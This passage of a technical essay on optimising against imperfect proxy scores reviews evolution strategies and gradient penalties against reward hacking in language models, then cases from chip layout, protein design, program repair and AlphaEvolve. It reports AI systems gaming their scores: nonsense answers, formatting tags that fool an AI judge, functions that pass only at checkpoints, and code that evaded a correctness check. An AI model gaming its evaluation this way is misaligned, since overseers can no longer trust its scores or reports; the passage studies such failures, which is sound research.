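*Evolution strategies* (ES) are a family of search methods that can estimate this slope from scores alone, even if U has jumps and no slope of its own. Qiu, Gan and colleagues use a simple version that repeats four steps.

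1. Draw N random disturbances, ε₁ to ε_N.
2. Score the N disturbed copies, x + σε₁ to x + σε_N.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Z₁ to Z_N.
4. Add (α/N)·(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) to x, where α is the step size.

Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction of the step, because the disturbances average zero. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a single extreme score. If one copy out of 30 lands on an exploit and the others all tie, its Z is 5.4 however high the exploit scores. But the step still points almost straight at the exploit, so the method depends on copies rarely landing there.

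The search should return x and not the highest-scoring copy of the run, because smoothing gives no assurance about any single copy.

### Training a language model to be brief

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to language models with billions of weights. Each solution is a complete model, and each disturbance changes all of its weights slightly. They claim that ES is less prone than reinforcement learning to *reward hacking*, the usual machine learning term for ending up at an exploit. They base this claim on an experiment in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, to give shorter answers.

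The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. For "What is the capital of France?" the shortest correct answer is "Paris", so any five-character answer earns the full reward. The training set had two questions, a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. The test set had eight questions, with 20 answers to each.

The baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Both methods used groups of 30 and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs at each setting. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO with a range of KL penalties β and ran ES without one. The February 2026 revision reports these results for the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

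| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None |

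With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The averages in the first two rows leave out the models that did this. A stronger penalty prevented the nonsense, and GRPO then scored about as well as ES. The clearest advantage of ES is that it didn't require finding the right penalty.

Qiu and colleagues also report that reward varied 15.5 times as much between runs with GRPO as with ES. This figure matches the largest spread in the GRPO rows divided by the smallest in the ES rows. For the highest-scoring setting of each method, the ratio is just under 5.

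The experiment is weaker evidence about exploits than the table suggests. On this scale, 0 means an answer 2,000 characters off the target length, so even a reward of 0.919 is about 160 characters off on average, and ES may not have optimised the proxy enough to reach its exploits. There were also only 12 runs, four at each of three values of σ. If one ES run in ten led to nonsense, there would be a 28 per cent chance of seeing none in 12 runs. The table also has no direct measure of V. Qiu and colleagues use the KL divergence as a stand-in for whether the model has kept its abilities, because the divergence correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions.

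Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to smoothing, because a hacked solution usually has no other high-scoring solutions around it. They also suggest that the difference could come from how the two methods choose each *token*, a word or part of a word. GRPO chooses tokens partly at random, so it can pick a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it. The disturbed ES copies always choose the most likely next token, which makes such accidents rarer whatever the shape of the peak. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Varying σ alone might have helped, but the step size was always set to half of σ. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing explanation still lacks direct evidence.

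The best support they cite for it is a 2018 experiment by Lehman and others on a network of about 167,000 weights. ES produced networks that tolerated changes to their weights better than networks trained with slopes estimated at a single point. The result shows that ES finds broad peaks, but not that broad peaks have a higher V.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, compared the variety of answers that reinforcement learning and ES produce. On grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning usually led when each model had one attempt at a problem. The two methods typically drew level at two attempts, and the lead of ES then grew with the number of attempts. A problem counted as solved if at least one answer was correct, so this lead helps a user who can recognise the correct answer. The comparison didn't measure reward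 hacking.

### Abilities outside the score

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, independently tested Qiu's code on two smaller models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by less than 5 percentage points. The gap was much larger for a Llama model with 1 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target. ES solved 15.2 per cent of the puzzles and GRPO solved 37.6 per cent. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar 16.8 per cent for ES, but only 14.9 per cent for their best reinforcement-learning baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that different implementations, settings or test procedures may explain such differences between the two papers. At least for this model, the original comparison may have used a weak baseline.

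They found a related kind of damage in their main experiment, although they did not look for exploits there. They trained a model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations. With ES, the Countdown score was near its maximum after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best level. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. If the user still wants the model to handle everyday questions, then under ES V kept falling after U had levelled off.

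Smoothing can't prevent this, because it averages only the score. A weight that has no effect on the score takes a random walk, and after t steps it has typically moved by α·√(t/N). With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown (α = 0.0005, N = 30 and σ = 0.001), this is about 0.002 after 500 steps, or twice the size of a typical disturbance (σ). In most of their Countdown models, they found that the weights had changed almost as they would in a random walk. Abdi and colleagues measured a total change about 1,000 times as large with ES as with GRPO.

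However, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that a large change in the weights did not necessarily lead to forgetting in tests on other tasks. During training, the safest course is to test the abilities that the score omits and to stop when they start to decline.

### Penalising steep slopes

Estimating a smoothed slope takes many scorings per step. *Gradient regularisation* looks for flat regions more directly, by subtracting a penalty for steepness from the proxy score. If J is the model's average proxy score and ∇J is the slope of J with respect to the weights, the training maximises

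J − γ·|∇J|²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The slope is zero at the top of a smooth peak, so the penalty doesn't lower the summit itself. In the example with three peaks, the exploit keeps its height of 10. But on the steepest part of its sides, U is 6.1 and the slope is 12.1. With γ = 0.1, the penalised score there is −8.6. The good peak's sides never have a slope above 1.6, so its penalty never exceeds 0.3. The penalty therefore puts a barrier around the exploit and leaves the good peak almost as easy to climb. A search that jumps over the barrier can still end at the exploit. (Real training also jitters about any summit it reaches, and on a narrow summit the jitter itself incurs a penalty.)

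Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason to expect higher V in flat regions. Research going back to 1997 had linked flat optima to good performance on new data scored in the same way. Ackermann and colleagues instead ask whether the score itself is right. They assume that true value changes only gradually between similar answers, so if the proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

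They turn this into a lower limit on the proxy's error. Suppose that with probability P, two of the model's answers are similar but differ in proxy score by more than K, and that the true values of such answers can differ by at most D. The error is the extra loss the proxy incurs when predicting which of two answers people prefer, compared with a perfect predictor. This loss is at least

2·(s(K) − s(D))²·P,

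where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a difference in score into the probability of a preference. For K = 4, D = 1 and P = 0.1, the limit is 0.013. The limit works in one direction only. Steep jumps imply errors, but their absence doesn't imply accuracy. The link between flat regions in the weights and gentle changes among answers also assumes answers that vary continuously, which text does not.

The most direct test of V used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small language model that could see the correct answer rated each response from 1 to 5, and this rating served as U. V was the share of test problems answered correctly.

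| Training against the judge | Model with 0.5 billion weights | Model with 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model went from solving over a third of the problems to solving almost none. In runs with the smaller model, the judge's ratings rose sharply while the model filled its answers with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The slope also increased when the hacking began. An engineer can measure the slope without knowing V, so a sudden increase is a reason to stop and check.

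The gradient penalty also did best when the proxy was a reward model trained on preferences. With this penalty, answers from a model with 3 billion weights beat reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with no penalty. This is weaker evidence about V, because the same language model supplied the preferences and judged the results.

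These results support avoiding steep regions better than the conciseness experiment does, because the maths test measured V directly and the unpenalised runs clearly reached exploits. But both studies involve exploits made of strange symbols, and such exploits may be unusually fragile.

### Broad exploits

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour a flat but wrong maximum, which could cause reward hacking. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no proxy with such a maximum. But one could arise if people who rate answers prefer longer ones, or ones that agree with them. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to reward length or flattery, and changing a few words of a long, flattering answer would barely affect either, so the reward would probably stay high.

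A broad error can remain after any amount of smoothing. In the earlier tilt example, V = 10 − (x − 50)²/100 and the proxy adds an error of 0.2x. Because the disturbances average zero, the average error is still 0.2x. Smoothing also lowers V by σ²/100 at every x. The highest score therefore stays at x = 60 for every σ.

Smoothing is harmful if the good solutions are the narrow ones. Suppose instead that the narrow peak, with height 10, is worth 10 and the broad one, with height 8, is worth −10. A perfect search on U then returns the narrow peak, which is the good solution, but a search with σ = 0.5 returns the broad one, which is the exploit. A program that won't run if one character is wrong is an example of a narrow good solution. Ackermann and colleagues concede a similar point about reasoning tasks, where only one answer in one exact format may have any value.

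Whether an exploit is narrow also depends on what the noise disturbs. In the conciseness experiment, replacing any character of a five-character nonsense answer leaves its reward unchanged. This exploit is therefore flat in the space of texts, and adding noise to the text would not help. Adding noise to the weights can help only if it easily disrupts the models that produce nonsense. A model's habit of flattering its users could be much harder to disrupt, and neither Qiu nor Ackermann tested such a habit.

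An engineer can check the premise before relying on it. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness by disturbing a model's weights 32 times and recording the largest fall in its average proxy score. The engineer could do the same for a few dozen high-scoring solutions from ordinary searches and measure V for each. If the solutions whose scores fall most also have the lowest V, smoothing is likely to help. If sharpness and V are unrelated, smoothing will probably just reduce performance. If the sharpest solutions have the highest V, smoothing will steer the search towards exploits.

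## Results from chip layout, protein design and program search

Designers of chips, proteins and software have run long searches on a proxy and then tested the results by routing the chips, growing the proteins in bacteria and checking the repaired programs by hand. The results ranged from slightly worse than hoped to almost entirely useless.

### Chip layout

Before engineers can wire a chip, they have to place its *macros*, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. They want the finished chip to be fast and use little power. Measuring speed and power takes a full run of commercial design software, which places the small cells around the macros and routes every wire. This is too slow for a search that tries millions of layouts, so the search needs a proxy score that is faster to compute.

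In 2021 researchers at Google described a reinforcement-learning method for this task in *Nature*, and later named it AlphaChip. It minimises a proxy cost, which in the version tested below is

wirelength + ½ · density + ½ · congestion.

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. A lower cost is better, so U is minus the cost. The cost has no term for timing, which is whether signals arrive in time for the chip's clock.

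Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran simulated annealing on the same cost function in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The results here come from the paper's late 2025 revision.

1. Start 80 annealers in parallel, half with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the chip and half with them packed from one corner.
2. Propose swaps, shifts, longer moves and shuffles of macros 24 per cent of the time each, and flips 4 per cent of the time.
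3. Cool geometrically from T = 0.005 to T = 0.00000001.
4. At nine points during the run, copy the 8 best layouts over all 80.
5. Return the layout with the lowest proxy cost.

On Ariane, a processor with 133 macros, each annealer makes about 48 million moves. Steps 4 and 5 both select by U, so they would favour exploits if there were any. The search also runs at low temperatures. At the starting temperature, it accepts an increase of 0.02 in cost less than 2 per cent of the time. Halfway through the run, the temperature is about 0.000007 and the annealer accepts even an increase of 0.0001 only once in 1.4 million attempts, so from then on it is practically a hill climber.

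Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on three designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also used much less compute. On one design it took 896 CPU-hours, compared with 21,507 for AlphaChip.

The methods rank differently when measured on the finished chips. The table shows results for BlackParrot, the design with 220 macros, in a 45-nanometre technology. The last column gives the total time by which signals arrive late.

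| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

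Of the six layouts, the one with the best proxy cost has the worst timing, and the one with the worst proxy cost has the best timing. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the better cost has the worse timing. This is an extreme case. On the largest design in the same technology, the same is true of 8 of 15 pairs, about as many as one would expect if cost and timing were unrelated.

The human layout scores worse than the annealed one entirely because of density and congestion, since the wirelength part is 0.054 for both. On the larger designs, AlphaChip also scored better than the human experts on congestion. But in the 7-nanometre technology, Cheng and colleagues found that both kinds of layout could be routed with either no violations of the manufacturing rules or very similar numbers of them. Once the wires fit, reducing congestion further apparently improves the score without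 improving the chip.

The two larger designs account for six cases. In all six, the human layouts had proxy costs 42 to 62 per cent higher than the annealed layouts, but the annealed layouts used 7 to 22 per cent more wire and 1 to 5 per cent more power. The human layouts had better timing in four cases and worse timing in two.

Annealing did better on the smallest design, Ariane, where it used 14 to 25 per cent less wire than the human experts in all three technologies. Its timing was worse in all three, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of missing features. However, most of these figures come from a single run, and timing varies a great deal between runs. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the 7-nanometre Ariane case with ten random seeds, total lateness ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, and the run in the main comparison was the worst of the ten. The average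 was 94 nanoseconds, not far from the human experts' 82.

In these ten runs, the proxy cost also helped little in choosing between finished layouts. The run with the lowest proxy cost had a lateness of 96 nanoseconds, slightly worse than the average, and the run with the best timing ranked only sixth by proxy cost. Among all 45 pairs of runs, the run with the lower proxy cost had better timing in 29 pairs and shorter wires in 20. With so few runs, neither count differs reliably from chance.

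All of these layouts are working designs, a few per cent worse than the best available, and none is an exploit like the one in the running example. The proxy's error here is closer to a general bias than to a large error on a few layouts. It leads every search to spread layouts out and reduce congestion somewhat more than is useful.

The only comparison between a weaker and a stronger annealer is with an earlier conference paper, in which the same group ran 320 annealers that never exchanged layouts. The new version lowered the proxy cost on two of the three 45-nanometre designs, by up to 26 per cent. Wirelength and power improved on all three, but timing improved on only one. Better search therefore still improved the quantities that the cost tracks. The timing result hints at over-optimisation, though variation between seeds could easily account for it.

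### The dispute with Google

Cheng and colleagues tested how well the proxy predicts the outcome on 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1.0. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, so the two agreed on 70 per cent of pairs. For power it was 0.32. For total lateness it was 0.09, which means agreement on 54.5 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy as an optimisation target is unsound.

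Their conference paper had reported similar figures of 0.26 for wirelength and 0.05 for both power and total lateness for the 45-nanometre version. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in defence of AlphaChip in *That Chip Has Sailed* and made four points about the proxy.

- The correlations are weak but positive, and proxies in machine learning are often only weakly correlated with the goal. Language models, for instance, learn by guessing the next word, which is a very noisy signal.
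- The conference paper counted only layouts with costs below 0.9, which left out most of its own results.
- It tested one design in an old technology, for which the weights on density and congestion probably needed adjusting.
- The developers of another placer, AutoDMP, used similar costs and found that they do correlate with the final results.

The second point is statistically correct, because restricting a sample to a narrow range of scores lowers almost any correlation. But a search returns only layouts from that range, so the low correlations there suggest that the last part of the search may not be worth running.

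Most of the reply concerns the comparison between methods. Goldie and colleagues objected that the conference paper had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, had collected experience with 26 processes instead of 512, had used half as many graphics processors, and had stopped training too soon. The revised assessment used Google's pre-trained model, 256 processes to collect experience, twice the recommended number of training steps and two 7-nanometre technologies. It reached the same conclusion about annealing. Google's production chips are not public, so outsiders still cannot repeat the tests that matter most to Google. Cheng and colleagues say that, as of November 2025, they know of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by another group.

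Goldie and colleagues also cite Google's adoption of 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI processor. In a blind test on 20 blocks in 2020, engineers ranked layouts by their final quality, and AlphaChip produced the best one most often, ahead of human experts and two commercial tools. Outsiders have not been able to check these results. If they are correct, they are compatible with a weak proxy. A search on a weak proxy can supply useful candidates if somebody measures V before accepting one, and Google's engineers had the final measurements when they chose.

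### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Designers want a sequence that living cells can produce, that stays dissolved, and that folds as intended. Testing one sequence in a laboratory takes too long for a search with hundreds of steps, so designers use a neural network that predicts the shape from the sequence.

The method known as *hallucination* starts from a random sequence, mutates it, and uses random acceptance to move towards sequences for which a neural network predicts a well-defined structure. Anishchenko and colleagues introduced it with a network called trRosetta. The review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* reports that 62 of the 129 designs they tested were soluble, with structures that looked as predicted. The review doesn't separate the two properties clearly, so 62 is best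 taken as an upper limit on the number that folded correctly. Even so, this was a good result for sequences that began as random strings.

*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to rings of several identical chains. The score combined two measures of confidence from AlphaFold2, a newer structure-prediction network, with a measure of how symmetrical the predicted ring was. Searches on chains of 65 to 130 amino acids usually converged within a few hundred steps.

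They chose 150 designs with confidence above 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried to produce them in *E. coli* bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. The few that were slightly soluble each failed at least one of the next two tests, which checked for the right number of chains in the ring and the right kind of internal structure, so none of the 150 designs met all the criteria.

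Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, for which AlphaFold2 makes confident predictions even though their physical properties are unrealistic. They kept each predicted backbone (the path of the chain through space) and discarded the sequences. They then generated 24 to 48 new sequences per backbone with a second network, ProteinMPNN, which had not been used in the original search, and kept those for which AlphaFold2 still predicted the right assembly.

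| Test | Original sequences | Redesigned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced in quantity and soluble | Virtually none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the intended ring | None confirmed | 50 |
| Number of chains confirmed by a stricter method | None confirmed | At least 21 |
| Median yield per litre | 9 mg | 247 mg |

Of the 71 soluble proteins, 67 had the expected kind of internal structure. The group determined seven crystal structures, which differed from the computer models by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The proxy was therefore accurate for the proteins' shapes but badly wrong for their sequences.

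This is close to the comparison Garrabrant proposed between climbed and sampled solutions with the same proxy score. The redesigned sequences had to reach a confidence of 0.75, a slightly higher threshold than the originals had to meet. Nearly all the sequences from hundreds of climbing steps failed, while most of those picked from a few dozen samples could at least be produced. Wicky and colleagues give the same reason, that dozens of evaluations leave much less room for overfitting than hundreds.

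But the samples came from ProteinMPNN, which proposes plausible protein sequences and so serves as the trusted base distribution that a quantilizer needs. Taking the best of 48 samples moves only 2.9 nats away from that distribution. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the lighter search and how much from the better starting distribution. Running the original search for 48 steps could separate the two, as could running a long search that starts from ProteinMPNN's sequences and keeps optimizing AlphaFold2's confidence.

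A second structure-prediction network would have given a warning with little extra effort. Wicky and colleagues scored the original and redesigned sequences with an updated version of RoseTTAFold, which the search had not used. It confidently predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned sequences, but not those of most of the original ones. The exploits were therefore largely specific to AlphaFold2, and requiring two proxies to agree works well in such cases. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, a 2023 study of ring-shaped single chains, later applied the idea to some 28,000 designs, checking them with AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and the older modelling program Rosetta. Of these, 21,021 passed all three checks.

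*Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, a small study from another laboratory, shows the same pattern in an attempt to build an enzyme's active site into a new protein. Neither the one hallucinated sequence nor two sequences from the first round of redesign with ProteinMPNN produced detectable protein, but six of eight from later rounds did. Redesign therefore doesn't always work the first time, although there are too few sequences to estimate success rates reliably.

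Searching against AlphaFold2 gave much worse sequences than searching against trRosetta (near zero, compared with 62 out of 129), even though AlphaFold2 predicts natural proteins more accurately. A proxy that is more accurate on average can be less accurate on the candidates it ranks highest. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because Anishchenko's trRosetta designs were mostly simpler, single chains and the two scores measured different things.

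### Patches that pass the tests

GenProg is a program that repairs software with a known defect. It changes the code and keeps the versions that pass the most test cases. The resulting set of changes is called a *patch*. The score U is the number of tests passed, and V is whether the patch removes the defect without breaking anything else. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

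In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches themselves and those of two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

| System | Patches examined | Pass all the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
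| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The five correct GenProg patches covered only 2 of the 105 defects. This is unusually firm evidence about V because Qi and colleagues supplied a fault-exposing test case for each patch they called incorrect.

Nearly three-quarters of the patches GenProg accepted did not give the right output on the tests they were counted as passing. Many of the tests checked only whether the program exited with code 0, the usual signal that it finished normally. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked nothing else, and GenProg accepted 137 wrong patches as a result.

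The tests for the programming language PHP had a different flaw. The script that ran them was itself written in PHP, and the test system ran it with the patched version of the language, so a patch could change how the test script behaved. If the patched version crashed badly enough, the test system could count the crash as a success. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed.

The second level is the test suite. Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test uses the defective feature, so removing that feature makes every test pass. One patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a known security hole that could let an attacker run code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

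GenProg's search method contributed little to this. For most defects, the original program already passed all the tests but one, so the score could rise by only one point and no partial improvements could guide the search. Qi and colleagues point out that the search easily becomes random under these conditions, and that RSRepair reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. To test how well deletion alone would work, they wrote Kali, which only removes code and tries the possible removals in a fixed order. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems.

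GenProg's search space contained many exploits and few or no correct patches. A later system, SPR, searches a larger space that contains correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's space. For most defects, then, even a perfect search of GenProg's space could return only an exploit or nothing. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests, it eventually returned no patches.

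No temperature would have helped here, because a warm search protects the user only if enough good solutions exist.

### Searches that use language models

Newer systems let a language model propose the changes to a program. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator runs the new versions and scores them, and the best go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe it as a local search in the space of programs. They tried it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object, such as a set of points or a function, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

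Georgiev and colleagues report that it also sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In some cases, a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every one of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between neighboring points. Other evaluators used a cheap language model for part of the score and got unreliable answers.

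In mathematics, people can often measure V exactly. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof and a third turned it into a form a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for this process, and the mathematicians checked it themselves. An exploit that reaches the proof stage wastes some time but does no further harm. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes AlphaEvolve's use on three other problems, gives mathematicians the job of designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics and supplying the proofs.

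An exact score is not always the easiest to optimize. In one problem, the goal is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but Georgiev and colleagues got faster and better results with a continuous score based on the distances between them. This score guides the search by improving as the cylinders get closer to touching. It also introduces some proxy error, because cylinders that almost touch score almost as well as cylinders that do. This error is harmless as long as someone checks the final arrangement exactly.

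In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Outside programmers tested some of the code and could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which had let some programs avoid the correctness check. As with GenProg's PHP patches, the program under test could interfere with the test.

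### Frequency, breadth and strength of search

Every annealed chip layout in the main comparison was usable, but almost none of the 150 original protein sequences and only 5 of the 414 GenProg patches were. Georgiev and colleagues give no count for AlphaEvolve. These figures don't measure how often such searches fail in general, because researchers are more likely to investigate and publish a striking failure.

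The difference may be partly because later steps in chip design can correct some of the proxy's mistakes. Once the macros are in place, commercial software places all the standard cells from scratch, routes the wires and then works further on timing. Program search has no similar step to correct a bad patch before a user installs it. Protein design also lacked a step to correct a bad sequence before it went into a living cell. When ProteinMPNN added one, the success rate rose at once.

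In these cases, exploits seem to have been easy to reach rather than rare, narrow spikes. Random search found GenProg's exploits as easily as genetic search did, so exploits must have made up a fair share of the patches within reach. In the protein searches, nearly all of the 150 designs that started from random sequences ended at bad ones, so the basins around the bad sequences must together have been very large. The main results don't show whether a few mutations would have ruined each bad sequence's score, and smoothing over mutations would help only if they would have.

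AlphaEvolve's grid exploit is narrow, because its cosine function would fail if the evaluator moved all its checkpoints by half a step. But infinitely many other functions dip between the checkpoints, so a search could find one quite easily.

No study here varied the temperature or the length of an otherwise unchanged search and measured V at each setting. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 and found that searches with more threads beat the best published result sooner. They also found that runs using only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs with a few cheaper models mixed in, perhaps because the weaker models added variety, which is a kind of noise in the search. They did not report how the number of threads or the mix of models affected cheating.

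RSRepair uses random search, which is in effect annealing at infinite temperature. Among patches that passed the tests, 95 per cent of GenProg's and 91 per cent of RSRepair's were wrong. This suggests that the search method made little difference, though RSRepair's developers tried it on only 24 defects, all of which GenProg had supposedly fixed.

Chip layout would be the easiest place to run the missing experiment. Cheng and colleagues have published their annealer, its results are repeatable for a given seed, and a standard run on Ariane takes about 3 hours on a fast server. Ten standard runs and ten runs ten times as long would take about two weeks, plus the time to route the results. Those twenty runs would be enough to detect a change of about half a per cent in wirelength or about a third in total lateness, judging by the variation between Cheng and colleagues' ten seeds.

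## Designing and repairing the proxy

When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg stronger tests but left its search method unchanged, it stopped returning wrong patches. Repairs to a score differ mainly in how much an engineer must know about V. Some require only the rules a solution must obey, while others require a measurement of V at every step of the search.

### Penalty weights

Many problems have constraints. A timetable, for example, can't put one teacher in two rooms at once. Annealing hardware can't enforce constraints directly, so engineers subtract a penalty from the score of every solution that breaks one. They then have to decide how large the penalty should be.

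Suppose a search must choose exactly one of three options, worth 5, 4 and 3. The score is the total value of the chosen options minus

L · (number chosen − 1)²,

where L is the *penalty weight*.

| Choice | L = 3 | L = 4.5 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −4.5 | −50 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | 6 | 4.5 | −41 |
| 5 and 3 | 5 | 3.5 | −42 |
| 4 and 3 | 4 | 2.5 | −43 |
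| All three | 0 | −6 | −188 |

At L = 3, an illegal choice of two options gets the best score, 6. The low weight created this exploit. Any L above 4 gives a legal choice the best score.

At L = 50, however, a search that adds or removes one option at a time can hardly move between legal choices. To swap the 4 for the 5, it must pass through a state with both options or neither, which means accepting a drop of at least 45. At a temperature of 20, an annealer accepts that drop about one time in ten, but it visits the 5 only 5 per cent more often than the 4. A temperature of 1 would clearly favour the 5, but the annealer then accepts the drop only about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. It therefore freezes before the temperature is low enough to clearly favour the 5.

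There is no barrier when L is between 4 and 5, because adding the 5 raises the score a little and removing the 4 then raises it again. But a warm annealer often breaks the constraint at these weights. At L = 4.5 and T = 1, the Boltzmann distribution gives illegal choices 38 per cent of the probability. Reducing this to below 5 per cent requires L = 7 at T = 1, but only L = 5.5 at T = 0.5. The right weight therefore depends on the temperature as well as the problem.

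In *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026) use the temperature to set the penalty weight. They prove that finding the lowest sufficient weight is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every problem. They therefore use a safe estimate.

1. Score a random sample of legal solutions to estimate their total Boltzmann weight.
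2. Count the illegal solutions by how badly they break the constraint, and assume that each has the best value any solution could have.
3. Find the L at which legal solutions hold the required share of the probability.

In the example, no choice is worth more than 12, so step 2 treats all five illegal choices as worth 12. For a legal share of 95 per cent at T = 1, the method gives an L of about 10.9, although 6.9 would be enough. With the larger L, the swap from the 4 to the 5 requires a drop of 5.9 instead of 1.9.

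In tests on three types of problem, simulated annealing mostly returned legal solutions as often as requested, with slight shortfalls at high temperatures. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose chip, always returned them more often than requested. On large problems nearly all its results were legal, which suggests that the weights were still too high. But they were far below a common simple estimate, which was several orders of magnitude too high on these problems.

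### A price instead of a penalty

A linear term that subtracts a fixed amount for each chosen option can replace much of the penalty. If that amount is 4.5 and there is no penalty at all, only the option worth 5 raises the objective, so the best choice is legal. There are also no barriers, because removing the option worth 4 gains 0.5 and adding the option worth 5 gains another 0.5.

Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026), in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, prove when a linear penalty, a fixed amount subtracted for each option chosen, is enough to enforce the constraint. Here exactly one option must be chosen. The first adds at most 5 and the second at most 4, so any linear penalty between 4 and 5 works. If choosing both earns a bonus of 3, the second option adds 7 once the first is chosen, and no linear penalty can be both below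 5 and above 7. A linear penalty of 6 still helps, because the weight on the quadratic penalty then only has to exceed 1 instead of 7.

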